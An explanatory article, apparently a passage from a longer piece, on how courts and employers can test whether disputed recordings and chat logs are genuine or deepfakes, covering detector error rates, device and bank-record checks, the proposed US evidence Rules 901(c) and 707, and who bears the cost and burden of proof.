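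No watermark can show that the cleaner's recording is real. If the cleaner uses an AI tool to make a muffled voice clearer, the new file may carry a mark indicating AI involvement, which could make the recording look fake. Daniel distinguishes between enhancement, which clarifies what a device recorded, and generation, which fills gaps with a model's predictions. The cleaner would be wise to keep the original, however bad it sounds.

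### Evidence outside the file

According to Daniel, only examining the source device consistently gives a reliable basis for calling a disputed image or video genuine. A phone's operating system records when each file appeared and which app made it, and a real photograph sits among thousands of others whose dates and file numbers are consistent with its own. If a threatening message appears in a screenshot but not in the phone's message database, notifications or backups, somebody probably faked it.

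The table applies this check and some others to the director's two cases.

| What the director asks for | Pike's forged chat log | The cleaner's genuine recording |
|---|---|---|
| The accuser's phone | No conversation, or one with a number that isn't Halloran's | The original file and its creation time, if the cleaner still has the phone |
| The other party's copy | Nothing on Halloran's phone, though a guilty person could have deleted it | None, unless the supplier recorded the conversation too |
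| Phone company records | The real owner of the number in the chat | Nothing, because the conversation took place in a room |
| Bank records | No transfer of 5,000 euros | A payment, if the supplier paid by transfer |
| Live questioning | Details that Pike has to invent | Who was on shift, and what happened before the recording starts |

Checking who owns the number would reveal the second-phone trick, but inspecting the message database would not. Bank records also exposed the forgeries in Daegu.

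These checks undervalue the genuine recording because a private conversation leaves few records, while a chat about a bank transfer should leave many. Pike could exploit this by claiming that Halloran took cash in the car park. The director would then have fewer records to check, though Pike would also have less evidence to offer.

Questioning Pike is useful mainly because the director can check the answers. Signs of nervousness are much less useful. The National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute advise judges to ask where a piece of evidence came from, who had access to it, whether anyone altered it and what else supports it. The director should ask Pike for details before Pike learns what the bank records show.

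The cleaner may not want to answer, because they could lose their job for coming forward. An outside lawyer could question the cleaner and have the phone examined without telling the director the cleaner's name. But Halloran would then have less chance to challenge the account, which matters a great deal if the anonymous source is someone like Pike.

### Adding detectors together

Ali proposes an easier form of corroboration: treating a picture as fake only when several detection methods agree. Four detectors and OpenAI's watermark check were tested on 200 AI-made pictures and 200 real photographs. When one flag was enough, the methods caught 98% of the AI-made pictures but also flagged 28% of the real photographs. Requiring two methods to agree lowered those rates to 91.5% of the AI-made pictures and 2% of the real photographs.

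This gives a likelihood ratio of about 46, which would raise a 20% suspicion to 92%. The ratio would probably be lower in real cases. The real photographs were at least 12 years old, so the programs may have been responding partly to their age, and all the AI-made pictures apparently came from one generator. One commercial detector, used alone, caught 84% of the AI-made pictures with no false alarms.

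The detectors' mistakes also overlapped. In a larger test of three free programs, the two with the most false alarms wrongly flagged 16.8% and 5.5% of real photographs. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would have flagged about 0.9% of the real photographs. At least two of the three programs wrongly flagged 1.7% of them.

Ali compares the approach to Scottish criminal law, which requires a second independent source for every crucial fact. The comparison is a little generous, because the detectors all examine the same file. The same objection applies to the proposal in *Can You Trust What You See?* to combine trained reviewers, AI screening and content credentials. A bank record fits the Scottish rule much better. Suppose a missing transfer is ten times as likely when an accusation is false as when it is true. The director could take the odds of a false accusation after the detectors'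 result and multiply them by ten, because errors in the bank's records are unrelated to the pixels in the file.

### What American courts require now

In an American federal court, Pike would have to satisfy Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The rule requires only enough support for a reasonable person to find that an item is what its presenter claims. The judge doesn't have to believe the item is genuine, and the jury decides how much weight it deserves. Testimony from someone with knowledge of the item is usually enough, so Pike could probably get the log admitted by swearing that the conversation took place. The cleaner could do the same for the recording by swearing to have made it.

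In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a 2026 federal case in Virginia, the defendant claimed that a recorded phone conversation was a deepfake. The court held a hearing and accepted the recording because a witness who knew the defendant's voice recognised it. According to the commentary in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' agenda book, this standard is too low for deepfakes because a good voice clone can fool people who know the speaker.

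Courts differ on what to do when someone raises the possibility of a deepfake without evidence. In *State v. Amyda*, an Iowa appeals court upheld the use of a video in a sexual abuse case because the defendant, who had been free to argue at trial that it was fake, had offered only "bare conjecture". New York's highest court took a different approach. According to a dissenting judge, the majority relied on mere surmise that somebody with "technical savvy" might have made a deepfake. Judge Troutman, who also dissented, asked how anyone could disprove such an unfounded accusation. These descriptions come from the losing side, but the worry is reasonable, because guilty people will always be able to object to a video if suspicion alone can keep it out.

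### The draft rule on suspected deepfakes

The committee's draft Rule 901(c) is meant to block unsupported claims of forgery while taking supported ones more seriously. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the committee's papers, describes the September 2026 version. The person objecting to an item would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding that generative AI fabricated all or part of it. The person offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. A witness's word would not ordinarily be enough at this second stage.

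The committee's reporter, law professor Daniel Capra, has suggested eight kinds of fact that could support an objection. They include missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, the lack of an original file, gaps in the record of who held the item, and independent evidence that contradicts it. Brinsa points out that at most two of the eight concern what a person can see or hear in the item itself.

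The rule would work well against Pike's log. Halloran could show that Pike has no original conversation and that the supposed message arrived during surgery. Pike would then need more than an oath, and would probably fail.

It could work badly for the cleaner. The leaked recording reached the director through a messaging app, so a guilty Halloran could truthfully say that it has no metadata and that nobody has produced the original. A judge might not consider that enough, but if one did, the cleaner would have to produce the phone and perhaps an expert. Several of Capra's eight signs are common in honest files, so they should count for more together than separately.

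Proposed Rule 707 often appears in the same news stories but deals with a different problem. According to the text quoted by Law360, it would apply the reliability requirements for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. The rule would not cover Pike's log, because Pike presents it as a record, not an analysis. It probably would cover a printout in which software rates the log 86% likely to be fake. That could protect the cleaner from a detector with a high false-alarm rate, but it could also stop an innocent Halloran from using a good detector without paying someone to explain it.

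### Where the reforms stand

Neither federal proposal was in force by early December 2026. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish Rule 707 for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. A year later, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) recommended no action on the rule for now. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that the rule could not take effect for more than three years.

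Rule 901(c) has made even less progress. According to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*, the committee decided in 2025 to keep it in reserve so it could act quickly if problems arose. U.S. Courts' *Request for Public Comment on Proposed Amendments to Federal Rules* (2026) includes neither proposal in its list of rules released for comment in August. The committee discussed deepfakes again on 15 October, but Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI.

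Some states are acting separately. A 2025 Louisiana law requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before offering it. Lawyers can easily make this first check because they can ask a client for the phone. The requirement doesn't cover people without lawyers, such as the Mendones plaintiffs. In California, a judicial task force is developing guidance for judges on AI-generated evidence, according to CivAI and the National Center for State Courts.

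The European Union has put duties on AI companies rather than on courts. Wu and colleagues report that the transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies with systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to the systems' output. A detailed code of practice is voluntary.

These duties should make marks more common in files from mainstream services. They offer less protection against Pike, who can take a screenshot, run a model on a home computer, or ignore the law.

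### Who pays and who waits

Answering a claim that a recording is fake can require expensive evidence that a large company can afford but a cleaner probably can't. In *DeMissie v. Ford*, a 2026 federal case in Nevada, a man suing a casino argued that somebody had inserted speech into security footage, and pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the picture. The police submitted a sworn statement from their systems administrator, the casino's owner submitted a forensic analyst's report, and the judge examined the footage before rejecting the claim.

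The Justice Department raised a similar problem with Rule 707. In a letter to the committee, it warned that very few litigants can afford to hire an expert as a precaution, and that the deadline for adding one may pass before an opponent objects. The department often presents machine-generated evidence itself, so it has an interest in keeping that easy. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, supported the rule's aim because the rule would hold such evidence to the standards for human experts.

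Ferraro, Avsec and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Deepfakes in Litigation, Arbitration, and Mediation*, suggest that arbitrators, who settle disputes privately, can appoint a neutral forensic expert. This prevents a contest between paid experts, but someone still has to pay the fee. They also warn that mediation has almost no formal evidence rules. An employee could privately show the mediator a fake video to push the employer into a settlement, and no judge would examine it.

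The cheapest approach is to start with checks that need no expert. Suppose a forensic examination costs 3,000 euros and is always correct. Examining all 100 accusations in the earlier example would cost 300,000 euros and expose 20 forgeries. That is 15,000 euros per forgery, three times the bribe in Pike's log. Asking to see the phone and the bank statement first would settle many cases for almost nothing.

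Delay also does harm, mostly to the accused. The Florida woman whose former boyfriend allegedly faked her messages waited eight months for prosecutors to drop the charges. But some decisions can't wait for an expert. Judge Scott Schlegel told NBC News that if someone went to a courthouse with a recording of a cloned voice making threats, judges would sign a restraining order "every single time". Refusing would be dangerous if the threat were real. A quick temporary order, followed by a prompt hearing, limits the harm whether or not the threat is real. Similarly, the director could take Halloran off purchasing, on full pay, until the bank replies.

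### Whether to shift the burden of proof

Accusers usually control the phone, the original file and the account of how they got it, which is the strongest reason to make them prove that their evidence is authentic. Halloran can only search for contradictions. Rule 901 requires so little from Pike that even a well-supported objection may not keep the log out. Judge Erica Yew worries that deepfakes could in practice force accused people to prove a negative, without anyone having decided that they should.

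Better detectors may not solve this. Brinsa reports that Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told the committee in October that she did not expect a scientific method for detecting AI-made images in the future. If her prediction is right, proof of authenticity will have to come from devices, records and witnesses. That will favor whoever has better records, which is likely to be a hospital rather than a cleaner.

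The law professor Ed Cheng argues that courts don't need a new rule. As fakes become common, he expects jurors to trust recordings less and to judge them by who presents them. Two replies in the committee's agenda book are that jurors could be fooled for a long time before they adjust, and that once they do, they will distrust genuine recordings too. But a stricter rule could also harm innocent defendants, who might have to prove that the real recordings they offer as alibis are authentic.

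Some invented figures show the trade-off. Suppose people offer courts 20 forged and 80 genuine recordings. Opponents find specific grounds for doubt in 14 of the forgeries and 24 of the genuine recordings, since genuine files also lose their metadata. The people offering these recordings then fail to authenticate 12 of the 14 forgeries. They also fail with 12 of the 24 genuine recordings, because they have lost the phone or can't afford an expert. The stricter rule therefore keeps out 12 forgeries and 12 genuine recordings, and forgeries fall from 20% of the recordings that juries hear to about 11%. If there were three times as many forgeries, the same rule would keep out 36 of them and the same 12 genuine recordings.

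The case for the rule therefore depends heavily on how common forgeries are, and the available figures are weak. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 federal judges in a survey had seen evidence challenged as a deepfake. Fewer than half of the judges who received the survey answered it, and the results could not include fakes that nobody questioned. In one Texas case, an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to someone's indictment. Nobody has established whether AI was involved. The government later dropped the case without a public explanation, and the committee learned of it only because a judge mentioned it in the survey.
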